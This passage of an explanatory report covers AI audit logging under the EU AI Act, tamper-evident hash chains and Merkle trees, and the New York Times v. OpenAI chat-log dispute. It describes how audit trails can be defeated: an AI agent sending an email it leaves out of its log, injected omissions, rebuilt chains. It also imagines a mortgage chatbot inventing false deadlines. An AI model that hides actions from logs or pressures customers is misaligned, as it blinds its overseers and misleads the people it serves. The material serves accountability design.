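It is uncertain whether such a log would satisfy a regulator, because the duty doesn't apply yet and both standards may change. One of the entries could also be hard to produce, because if the company rents its language model from another firm, it may not learn about every change to the model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company remains legally responsible for the whole system even though the Act entitles it to only general information about the model.

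The table has no row for the text of the summaries. The recruiter makes the final decision and may rely on the summary more than on the score, so the provider has a weak case for not logging the summaries. It could argue that the scores determine the ranking, that the summaries only save the recruiter time, and that storing them would mean keeping more personal data. Punzi and colleagues suggest logging inputs, outputs and metadata, which would include the summaries. But the provider first decides what to log, and its reasoning may go unchallenged until an authority asks to see it.

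### Warmer and cooler summaries

Suppose two applicants for an accounting job have equally good records and both score 82. The system summarises them like this:

> Applicant 114 led a team of six through a difficult merger and delivered the accounts on time.

> Applicant 207 had a team of six during a merger and met the deadline for the accounts.

Both summaries are accurate. The first makes its subject sound more capable, but nothing in the table would record the difference, because the software ran without error, the scores are equal and the recruiter did not overrule anyone. A bias monitor that compares scores or shortlisting rates would not raise an alert either, unless the wording had already changed whom the recruiter shortlisted.

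If the provider had stored the summaries, a reviewer could look for patterns that no single summary would reveal. For example, the cooler wording might go mainly to applicants whose CVs the system translated. To check, the reviewer could take 300 applicants with scores between 80 and 85, half of them with translated CVs, and count the summaries that use verbs such as "led" and "delivered". The reviewer might find these verbs in 96 of the 150 summaries of untranslated CVs (64%) and 54 of the 150 summaries of translated ones (36%).

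The reviewer would still have to check that the applicants were equally good. The same model may have produced both the scores and the summaries, and if it marks translated CVs down, an applicant with a translated CV and a score of 82 may be better than one with the same score in the other group. People with hiring experience could grade the original CVs without seeing the scores or summaries, so the log would have to link to those CVs.

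To compare applicants by ethnicity or disability, the reviewer would also need data that most employers avoid collecting. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers, so the employer could lawfully run the comparison. However, the permission is exceptional and does not require anyone to check for bias.

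The word count wouldn't show what caused the difference. People who write in a second language may describe their own work more modestly, and the system may have copied their tone. A paired test, in which a tester changes only one detail of a CV, could separate these explanations if the provider had kept the prompt and the model version.

Finding out whether the summaries affected hiring would be even harder. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verify a biometric match but has no such rule for recruitment, so the log might not identify the recruiter. The log also might not show whether the recruiter opened the CV or read only the summary. Even with that information, the employer would need a comparison group of recruiters who saw the same applicants with neutral summaries or none.

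### Who can demand the logs, and who has to read them

Under Article 21, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's automatically generated logs from the provider, and must treat them as confidential. These provisions give rejected job applicants no such right, but Article 86 entitles them to an explanation from the employer. Punzi and colleagues describe this explanation as clear and meaningful details of the main elements of the decision. With only an explanation of their own rejection, applicants can't compare the wording of their summary with anyone else's.

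The Act requires monitoring but doesn't require anyone to read individual log entries. The employer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance. Both could do much of this with a dashboard of error rates and average scores. If the instructions don't cover the tone of summaries, the employer may have no reason to check it.

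An authority is most likely to ask for logs after a complaint or a serious incident. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities of any they identify. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that these duties will require investigators to reconstruct what a system did and what state it was in at the time. Reconstruction works best when someone knows which event to investigate. A thousand slightly cool summaries contain no obvious incident, and the six-month minimum retention period may have passed by the time someone notices the pattern. Investigators would also need assurance that nobody had altered the log, which is a separate technical problem.

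### Chatbots and the ban on manipulation

General chatbots mostly fall outside the logging duty, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The bank's mortgage chatbot would probably be outside it too, because it explains fixed and variable rates, while Annex III covers systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy.

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain manipulative practices in any AI system, high-risk or not. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The 2026 amendment adds bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child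 sexual abuse material, which do not concern persuasion.

Suppose the mortgage chatbot had hurried customers with the false "ends tonight" deadline. A case under Article 5 would need several kinds of evidence:

- **The technique.** The transcripts and the bank's product calendar would together establish the false deadline.
- **The aim or the effect.** A system prompt with an instruction to invent deadlines would be strong evidence of an aim. Without one, investigators would have to show that the message impaired customers' judgement.
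- **The decision.** Investigators would need to show that customers chose differently because of the message. If the bank had tested two versions of the chatbot, they could compare the choices of customers who saw the deadline with those of customers who didn't.
- **The harm.** Bank records might show that customers later paid large charges to leave the fixed deal.

The Google DeepMind experiments suggest that counting manipulative phrases would not be enough. Warmer or cooler wording would be even harder to detect, because each answer could be accurate and have only a small effect on any one customer. The high-risk logging duty doesn't cover the mortgage chatbot, so the bank may also have deleted the transcripts and old system prompts before anyone thought to compare them.

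## Building a complete and tamper-evident record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, but it doesn't prescribe a technique for showing that nobody has rewritten the record. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose a design that makes rewriting detectable. They have published a small working version as open-source software.

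In one example, a customer follows guidance from a bank's mortgage chatbot, and the bank's underwriters later say the recommended mortgage doesn't suit the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were running that day, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Many organisations would have to piece this together from code repositories, configuration files and emails.

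### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, pieces of code called emitters send a structured record of each relevant event, such as the end of a training run, a change to the chatbot's settings or an answer to a customer. People also record their own decisions: approvals, waivers that allow a limited exception to a rule, and formal statements, such as one that a licence covers the training data. Each decision record includes the name of the person responsible and their reasons.

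The store layer adds each record to the end of a single log and links it to the previous one. In the use layer, auditors check the links, filter the records and compare versions of the system. They can also export a selection as evidence, and the log can record who exported what.

Every record has the same core fields:

- an event number, a timestamp and the type of event
- the system and the actor, meaning the person or program that caused the event
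- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free-form field for details, such as the settings in force
- two hashes, which link the record to its predecessor, and an optional digital signature

Ojewale and colleagues also want the trail to link outputs to the decisions they influence, a requirement missing from ISACA's and Tallam's lists. In the mortgage case, the trail would then include the adviser's telephone call. Their software has no ready-made event for such a call, so the bank would have to define one.

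For individual answers, the design suggests logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to a fuller log with stricter access. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives an unrelated one. The software uses SHA-256, a function that produces 32-byte hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the bank later produces the full answer, an auditor can hash it and check whether it matches the log.

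This protects customers' privacy, but it makes the audit trail nearly useless for studying framing. Two answers that praise the fixed deal in slightly different words have completely different hashes, so a reviewer can count the answers but can't compare their wording. If the bank keeps the trail for ten years and the fuller log for six months, it will eventually hold proof of thousands of answers that it can no longer read.

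The bank could put regular measurements of its outputs in the details field, such as the share of answers that mention the repayment charge. Developers seldom log anything similar. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects and found that measures of fairness, privacy and explainability were not part of current logging practice, though commercial systems may differ (*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, 2025).

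### A hash chain with three entries

In the store layer, each entry's hash covers its own content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the mortgage trail has three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: the chatbot answers the customer | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 5 March: an adviser reads a summary of the chat | 7c1e | a94b |
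| 3 | 9 March: the customer signs | a94b | 30df |

Entry 1 has no predecessor, so "GENESIS" serves as a fixed starting value. After a complaint, someone at the bank changes entry 2 to say that the adviser read the full chat. The auditor's program recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets e218, but the stored hash is a94b, so the check fails.

A more careful forger would also replace the stored hash with e218. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would still contain a94b as its previous hash, so the check would fail there. To pass every check inside the log, the forger would also have to correct entry 3 and recalculate its hash, which might become 5b07. Only someone outside the bank who had noted the original final hash, 30df, could then tell that the history had changed.

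In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how well a chain detects tampering. They edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The chain detected every swap and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed edits and deletions of the final entry because no later entry could reveal them.

### Finding one record among a billion

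To connect an old entry to a trusted final hash, an auditor has to recalculate the hash of every entry in between. In a log with a billion entries this is slow, and the auditor would need a copy of all of them. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by arranging the hashes in pairs.

In a log of four records, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each record, then hashes the results for A and B together and the results for C and D together. The operator then hashes those two values into a single value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks whether the final value equals the root.

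The proof for four records needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so thirty hashes are enough for a billion records. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes. The proof reveals none of the other customers' answers. Proofs in working systems can be larger. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

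The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can check that a log contains a certificate. *RFC 9162*, the IETF's technical standard for the system, also describes an efficient way to prove that today's log contains everything in an earlier version. An auditor who kept last month's root can therefore detect a deletion without rereading the log.

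### What reconstructing an answer requires

A tamper-evident log is little help if it lacks the information an investigator needs. To reconstruct how the chatbot came to give its answer on 3 March, the investigator would need:

- **The full input**, including earlier messages in the conversation, because they also affect the reply.
- **The system prompt** as it stood at that moment.
- **The retrieved documents**, such as the product sheet. The bank may have revised the sheet since, so a link to the current version isn't enough.
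- **The tool calls and their results**, for example a lookup of that day's interest rates.
- **The exact model version**, since a provider can update a model without changing its public name.
- **The sampling settings**, which control how the model chooses among possible next words.

The design by Ojewale and colleagues records identifiers for several of these, such as a prompt template's number, but that number is useful only if the bank has also kept the template.

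Even with all this information, rerunning the prompt may give a different text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token. A fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes random choices repeatable, but neither setting guarantees an identical answer.

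The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Real models keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

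The difference is usually far too small to matter, but if two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test of thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds. Divergences were rare and occurred mainly at a few token positions.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the service. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, but the basic version of its method reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The LLM-42 project enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. A bank that rents its model can use neither method unless the provider offers it.

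The log therefore has to contain the answer as well as the inputs. If the bank kept only the inputs and a rerun produced an answer that mentioned the early repayment charge, the bank couldn't tell whether the customer had seen that warning. The bank can still use reruns to measure tendencies, such as how a line in the system prompt affects the answers, because that doesn't require any run to match the original.

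### The cost of storing a billion answers

Suppose a large provider's systems produce a billion outputs a day, and each takes up 4 kilobytes, or roughly 650 English words. That comes to 4 terabytes a day and about 1.5 petabytes a year, before compression or backup copies.

The inputs can take more space than the answers. If each record also included 40 kilobytes of conversation and retrieved documents, the total would rise to 44 terabytes a day and 16 petabytes a year. The provider can reduce this by storing repeated material, such as a system prompt, only once and logging its hash with each answer.

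Making the log tamper-evident adds little to the storage it needs. An event record in Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system takes 512 bytes, so a billion records a day would take up about half a terabyte. Reading the answers is a far bigger obstacle than storing them. At one minute per answer, it would take more than two million people working eight hours a day to read a billion answers daily. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that auditors will need software to summarise such logs and pick out anomalies, which their own program doesn't do.

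### What a valid log can't prove

A hash chain protects only the records written to it. If an engineer switches off logging for one group of customers, the system's answers to those customers never enter the chain, and the chain still passes every check.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every such email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

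Zhao and colleagues also prove that better signatures can't reveal an action that an agent leaves out of its log. In one case, an agent sends two emails and a person approves both. In a second case, the agent also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, including its signatures and hashes, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. The verdict "every email was approved" would be false in the second case, so the only safe verdict is that the claim is undecidable.

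The proof assumes that the agent or the team running it can leave out entries, which is often true. In an experiment cited by Zhao and colleagues, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Entries can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two processes wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message. With eight processes, the loss was 31.32%. If the remaining entries formed a valid chain, an auditor who checked only the hashes would not notice the missing records.

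The log's owner can also rebuild the whole chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds per event on an ordinary Apple computer. At that rate, the owner could alter an early entry and recalculate a million later ones in under a minute. The owner could also keep two valid versions and show one to a regulator and the other to a court. In the researchers' tests, neither the chain nor the Merkle tree alone detected this, because each version was internally consistent.

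### Sequence numbers, receipts and outside witnesses

The simplest way to detect missing records is to number each request before the model answers it. If the log goes from 4,017 to 4,019, a record is missing. This catches crashes and careless deletions, but not an owner who renumbers everything while rebuilding the chain or an answer that bypassed the numbering.

Receipts let people other than the log's operator hold some of the evidence. When someone submits a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide it, that is evidence of wrongdoing or a fault.

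A bank could give each customer such a receipt with the chatbot's answer. If some customers kept their receipts and someone checked them, the bank could no longer drop the entry unnoticed. A customer who never got a receipt would have nothing to show. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes receipts for the actions of AI agents, notes a related weakness: a log can return several valid receipts and leave out others, and the person asking can't tell that any are missing. The paper suggests sending receipts to several independent logs, so that all the logs' operators would have to collude to hide one.

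An outside witness makes it much harder to rebuild the chain unnoticed. The owner regularly publishes the latest root or sends it to someone the owner doesn't control. Any later version of the log that doesn't match the root must be false. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, so the owner can't show different versions to different people. The witnesses must be independent of the owner, since a log kept inside the owner's organisation still requires outsiders to trust the owner.

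Publishing roots is cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and estimated a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events with one root for every 100 events. With these published roots, they detected every split log in their tests. Because the fee depends on the number of roots rather than events, publishing one root a minute at their estimated 0.23 cents each would cost about $3.30 a day, even for a billion answers. The owner could still rewrite answers recorded since the last root was published. Blockchain fees also fluctuate, and the estimate assumes a low-cost network.

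In the European Union, an owner can instead buy a timestamp from an officially qualified provider. *Mandato* (2026) points out that EU law then presumes that the timestamped data has not been altered, which could matter more to a court than a blockchain entry.

A witness can confirm that the history hasn't changed since it saw the root, but not that the history was complete to begin with. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their aims. To detect omissions, Zhao and colleagues propose a second record, written by someone outside the audited party's control. An auditor then checks each record for entries missing from the other. For the mortgage chatbot, the provider's bill might serve as the second record. If the provider charged the bank for 41,200 answers in March and the bank's log contains 41,150, the bank has to account for the other fifty. The comparison would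 miss any answer that appears in neither record.

Website certification is moving towards a stronger solution. Under the IETF's draft standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), proof that a certificate is in the log becomes part of the certificate itself. An unlogged certificate is therefore incomplete, and a browser can reject it. A bank could similarly program its website to display only AI answers that come with proof that they were logged. But this works only while the bank leaves the check in place, and rejecting an unlogged answer after a customer has read it can't undo its effects.

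### When a record counts as saved

A crash can erase a record even if nobody tampers with the log. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory before writing it to disk. If the system releases an answer and the power fails before that write finishes, the customer has an answer that is missing from the log. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that cryptography cannot close this gap. A system must either wait until the record is on disk before it releases the answer or risk losing the record in a crash.

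Beshane built a program that checks each request to an AI system against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the log entry is durable, meaning that the disk had confirmed the write before the program replied. If a write fails, the program stops instead of continuing with a gap in the log.

He measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers and requests of 2,048 bytes:

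| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no log | 0.94 microseconds | about 1.7 million |
| Signed record, held in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, confirmed on disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk made the program more than a hundred times slower. A single user would hardly notice 16 milliseconds, since a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer. The limit on volume is more serious. A billion answers a day is about 11,600 per second. One such computer could log them all in memory, but confirming each one on disk would take about 48 computers. Adding workers didn't help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order.

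These figures come from one computer running a simple policy check, not from a working chatbot service. Other disks would give different results. Beshane says his earlier paper on the project reported speeds that its published software did not reproduce. For the new version, he chose the main comparison in advance and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the code.

Confirming that each record is on disk protects only that record. A separate step, which takes 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records, groups saved records into signed Merkle trees. An answer can therefore be on disk for some time before it is in a signed tree, and Beshane notes that a dishonest operator can suppress it in that period. The program also accepts whatever model name the calling software supplies, so if the name is wrong, the log will preserve the error.

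### Erasing text from an unalterable log

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If a customer's words are part of a hash chain, deleting them breaks the chain. Keeping them may be unlawful and also exposes customers if a court orders the company to hand over its logs, an issue that arose in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

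Several designs avoid the conflict by storing the text outside the chain. The bank encrypts each conversation, and the chain contains only a hash of the text, the time and a few identifiers. To erase the conversation, the bank destroys the encryption key. If no copy of the key survives, nobody can read the text, even from old backups. The hash stays in the chain, which still passes its checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, also clears the encrypted text after the retention period and adds an entry to the chain to record the erasure.

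Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each event's key from a key for its batch, so that an auditor can receive the keys to three events without gaining access to the rest. But destroying one event's key doesn't make the event unreadable while the batch key exists, because the company can calculate the event's key again. The company can also recalculate the batch key from the master secret it comes from. A company that expects erasure requests would do better to give each conversation its own random key.

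The remaining hash can also leak information. Beshane warns that hashing doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. If the erased text was a short standard sentence such as "Your application was declined", anyone with the log could hash that sentence and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a random value to each text before hashing and destroying that value along with the key.

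Destroying a key may not always satisfy the law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps the data and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. An account number and a time may be enough to identify a customer. Even a log of erasures can create legal problems. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) mentions a company that Belgian regulators reprimanded in 2022 because its logs contained too much information about people's erasure requests.

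After an erasure, a reviewer can still prove that the chatbot answered a customer on 3 March and that the bank later destroyed the text, but can no longer tell whether the answer mentioned the repayment charge. A bank could exploit this by erasing embarrassing answers and claiming to protect privacy. If the log records every erasure, a reviewer can at least check whether the erasures cluster around one product or one disputed week.

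## ChatGPT's logs in the New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles without permission. A federal court in Manhattan later combined the case with others brought by newspapers and authors. The publishers object to OpenAI's use of their articles to train its models, and claim that ChatGPT reproduces parts of them in its answers. ChatGPT's output logs contain the best evidence about those answers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her decisions.

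### The order to keep everything

OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered the company "to preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

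According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad, conflicted with the company's promises to users and rested on speculation that the data might contain something useful.

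Wang thought it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI or to decide whether deletions would bias a later sample, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Bias is a reasonable concern. Suppose people delete half of the chats in which ChatGPT reproduces a paywalled article, but only a tenth of their other chats. The rate of copying in a sample of the surviving chats would be only about 56% of the true rate.

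Stein left the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement the two sides had negotiated, which ended the general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from selected accounts.

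The chats OpenAI set aside date from April to September 2025, and the company said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access them. The sample that the parties disputed next doesn't include them, because it covers December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, that sample also excludes deleted and temporary chats. The order therefore kept many private conversations in storage but couldn't restore those that users had deleted in ChatGPT's first two years.

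### Twenty million conversations out of how many?

In May 2024, the publishers first asked for chats related to their articles. OpenAI (2025) explained in a brief of 10 December 2025 why it hadn't simply searched for them. The company compresses old conversations before moving them to offline storage, and afterwards only some metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every chat that mentions the New York Times, it would have had to decompress billions of conversations. The parties therefore agreed to decompress a sample.

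The publishers and OpenAI took months to agree on the size of the sample of ChatGPT conversations. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million in July but accepted 20 million in August. They then sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had chosen using metadata from OpenAI.

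Wang wrote in her December order that the sample had reduced the logs at issue "from tens of billions to 20 million", and Stein accepted this description in January. If "tens of billions" means at least 20 billion, the sample is at most 0.1% of OpenAI's logs, so the figure of 0.5% in some accounts of the case, including *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), is wrong. That figure would put the total at 4 billion.

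### Whole sample or search results

In October 2025, the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant ones, which it proposed to find with keyword searches and *n-gram matching*, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles. For the other conversations, it offered the results of classifiers but not the text. The publishers could then have learned how many chats concerned news, but they would have had to rely on the classifiers, and someone would have needed to measure the error rates.

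OpenAI's main argument was that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If 99.99% are irrelevant, that leaves about 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI's brief cites a lower estimate from the publishers and their expert of 0.001% to 0.006%, or between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations.

The publishers objected that agreeing on search terms would reveal their lawyers' preparation, which US law protects. OpenAI replied that both sides had used such searches for months elsewhere in the case without raising the problem. Data Privacy + Security Insider, a legal blog, gives a stronger reason to distrust the offer: if one party controls the tools and decides what counts as a match, the other can't check that the results are complete or test a different theory.

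Nobody was going to read the whole sample, which would take one person about 167 years at one minute per conversation and 2,000 working hours a year. Under either plan, a program had to search the conversations first, so the parties were arguing about who would design the search and whether the publishers could look at the rest of the sample.

In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to hand over the full sample. The parties disputed whether they had previously agreed to this, but she wrote that it didn't matter. She found that OpenAI had not explained why its removal of identifying details and the existing protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence, were inadequate to protect users' privacy. She also cited a similar case in which a court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered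 its sample and that those records were individual queries and responses, not whole conversations.

When Wang refused in December to reconsider, she explained more fully why the unrelated chats mattered. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work, and ordinary conversations are evidence for or against it.

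Stein upheld the magistrate judge's orders on 5 January 2026. He wrote that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as the ABA Journal reports in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He could overturn her decision on evidence only if it failed that test, so he didn't have to decide whether the full sample was the best choice. He also found that OpenAI had cited no legal authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

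The court's reasoning on relevance is convincing. If OpenAI bases its argument on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, the publishers should be able to examine that use with their own methods. However, that doesn't settle how much privacy the users should lose.

### What de-identification leaves exposed

The users in the sample aren't parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. To protect them, the court relied on the reduction to 20 million conversations, the protective order and de-identification (removing details that point to a person). In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI says it scrubs personal identifying information and other sensitive details such as passwords. Only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds that access controls are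 meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

In two sworn declarations, OpenAI's witnesses said the scrubbing isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as confidential source code, a trading strategy, medical details or someone's finances. Suppose a user writes: "I'm Anna Berg, the only vet on the island, and I'm being treated for epilepsy. Should I tell the practice?" The scrubbing would remove her name, but a reader who knows the island would still recognise her and learn about her illness.

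In its brief, OpenAI also mentions a 2006 case in which the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one user from her queries. The comparison is imperfect because AOL's release kept each user's searches together, while OpenAI's sample includes at most one conversation in a thousand. Even someone with 1,000 chats would have, on average, no more than one in the sample. But a single long conversation can contain as much about a person as a list of searches.

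OpenAI relied mainly on an appeals court ruling in *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped phone calls because the judge hadn't limited it to relevant ones. Stein distinguished that case because the government had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. The distinction is legally sound, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness has not agreed to let a newspaper's consultants read the question.

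OpenAI also complained of a double standard. The Times had invoked reporters' privilege to protect its employees' conversations with OpenAI's models, and Wang had refused to order the newspaper to hand them over. OpenAI argued that she never explained why private details in those chats deserved more protection than private details in other users' chats.

### 88 million more logs and a motion for sanctions

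On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs can show how well the filter works, but not how often ChatGPT copied text without it. Wang postponed ruling on the publishers' request for sanctions, or penalties for misconduct in the lawsuit.

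The publishers filed a new sanctions motion on 9 July 2026, relying heavily on testimony from Vinnie Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify about Project Giraffe, its internal work on limiting such copying. Wang had found in January that Monaco was unprepared for his first deposition, and she ordered a second. Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* reports the publishers' claim that the second deposition, in April, contradicted what OpenAI had told them and the court for two years. Crane-Newman writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. The public version of the motion omits Monaco's exact admissions.

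The publishers allege that OpenAI could search its training data and output logs for their articles all along, concealed this, and deleted billions of ChatGPT responses in violation of the preservation order. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the publishers also claim in the motion that OpenAI had two undisclosed samples, of about 10 million and 78 million chats, and that it made the data it handed over unusable with about 19 billion redactions. The two samples total about 88 million chats, so they may be the logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March.

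In the motion, The New York Times (2026) and the other publishers ask Wang's court to treat it as established that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial and systematic copying. They also ask the court to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. On 14 August it filed its opposition, denying that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case, whose latest entry is from 30 October 2026, lists neither the motion nor a ruling on it.

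The allegation about search tools matters most for the earlier dispute, because OpenAI had justified sampling by saying that its archive wasn't readily searchable. OpenAI may have had a tool that worked on decompressed samples but not on the archive. If so, the publishers could fairly complain that OpenAI hid the tool, but searching the whole archive might still have been impractical.

### Twenty-four verbatim outputs

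The sample has since become evidence in the main dispute. Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In its brief of 23 October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This count is only OpenAI's claim, and the full brief is under seal. The protective order also keeps the conversations confidential, so outsiders can't check the count the way they could check chats that cities released under freedom-of-information laws. The publishers' final replies were due on 20 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer*.

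Taken at face value, 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. Another random sample of the same size could produce a somewhat different count by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 36. In an archive of 20 billion conversations, the same rate would mean about 24,000 verbatim outputs, with a range of about 15,000 to 36,000. OpenAI and the publishers can therefore both be truthful if OpenAI calls verbatim copying very rare and the publishers say it happened thousands of times.

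The count also depends on how many identical words in a row the expert required before calling an output verbatim. It doesn't include close paraphrases, and the sample doesn't include deleted chats. If the publishers win their sanctions motion, the court could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

### What a random sample can establish

The precision of a random sample from a large archive depends almost entirely on the number of items drawn, not on the share of the archive they represent. Wang's order mentions Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose that number. To measure a feature found in about half of all conversations to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 9,604 random conversations, whether the archive holds 4 billion or 40 billion.

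Rare features need far more. If a sample contains a few hundred relevant conversations, chance makes the count vary by roughly its own square root, and the 95% margin is about twice that. At the publishers' lower estimate of 0.001%, the three sample sizes they proposed or accepted would have given these results:

| Sample | Expected relevant conversations | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
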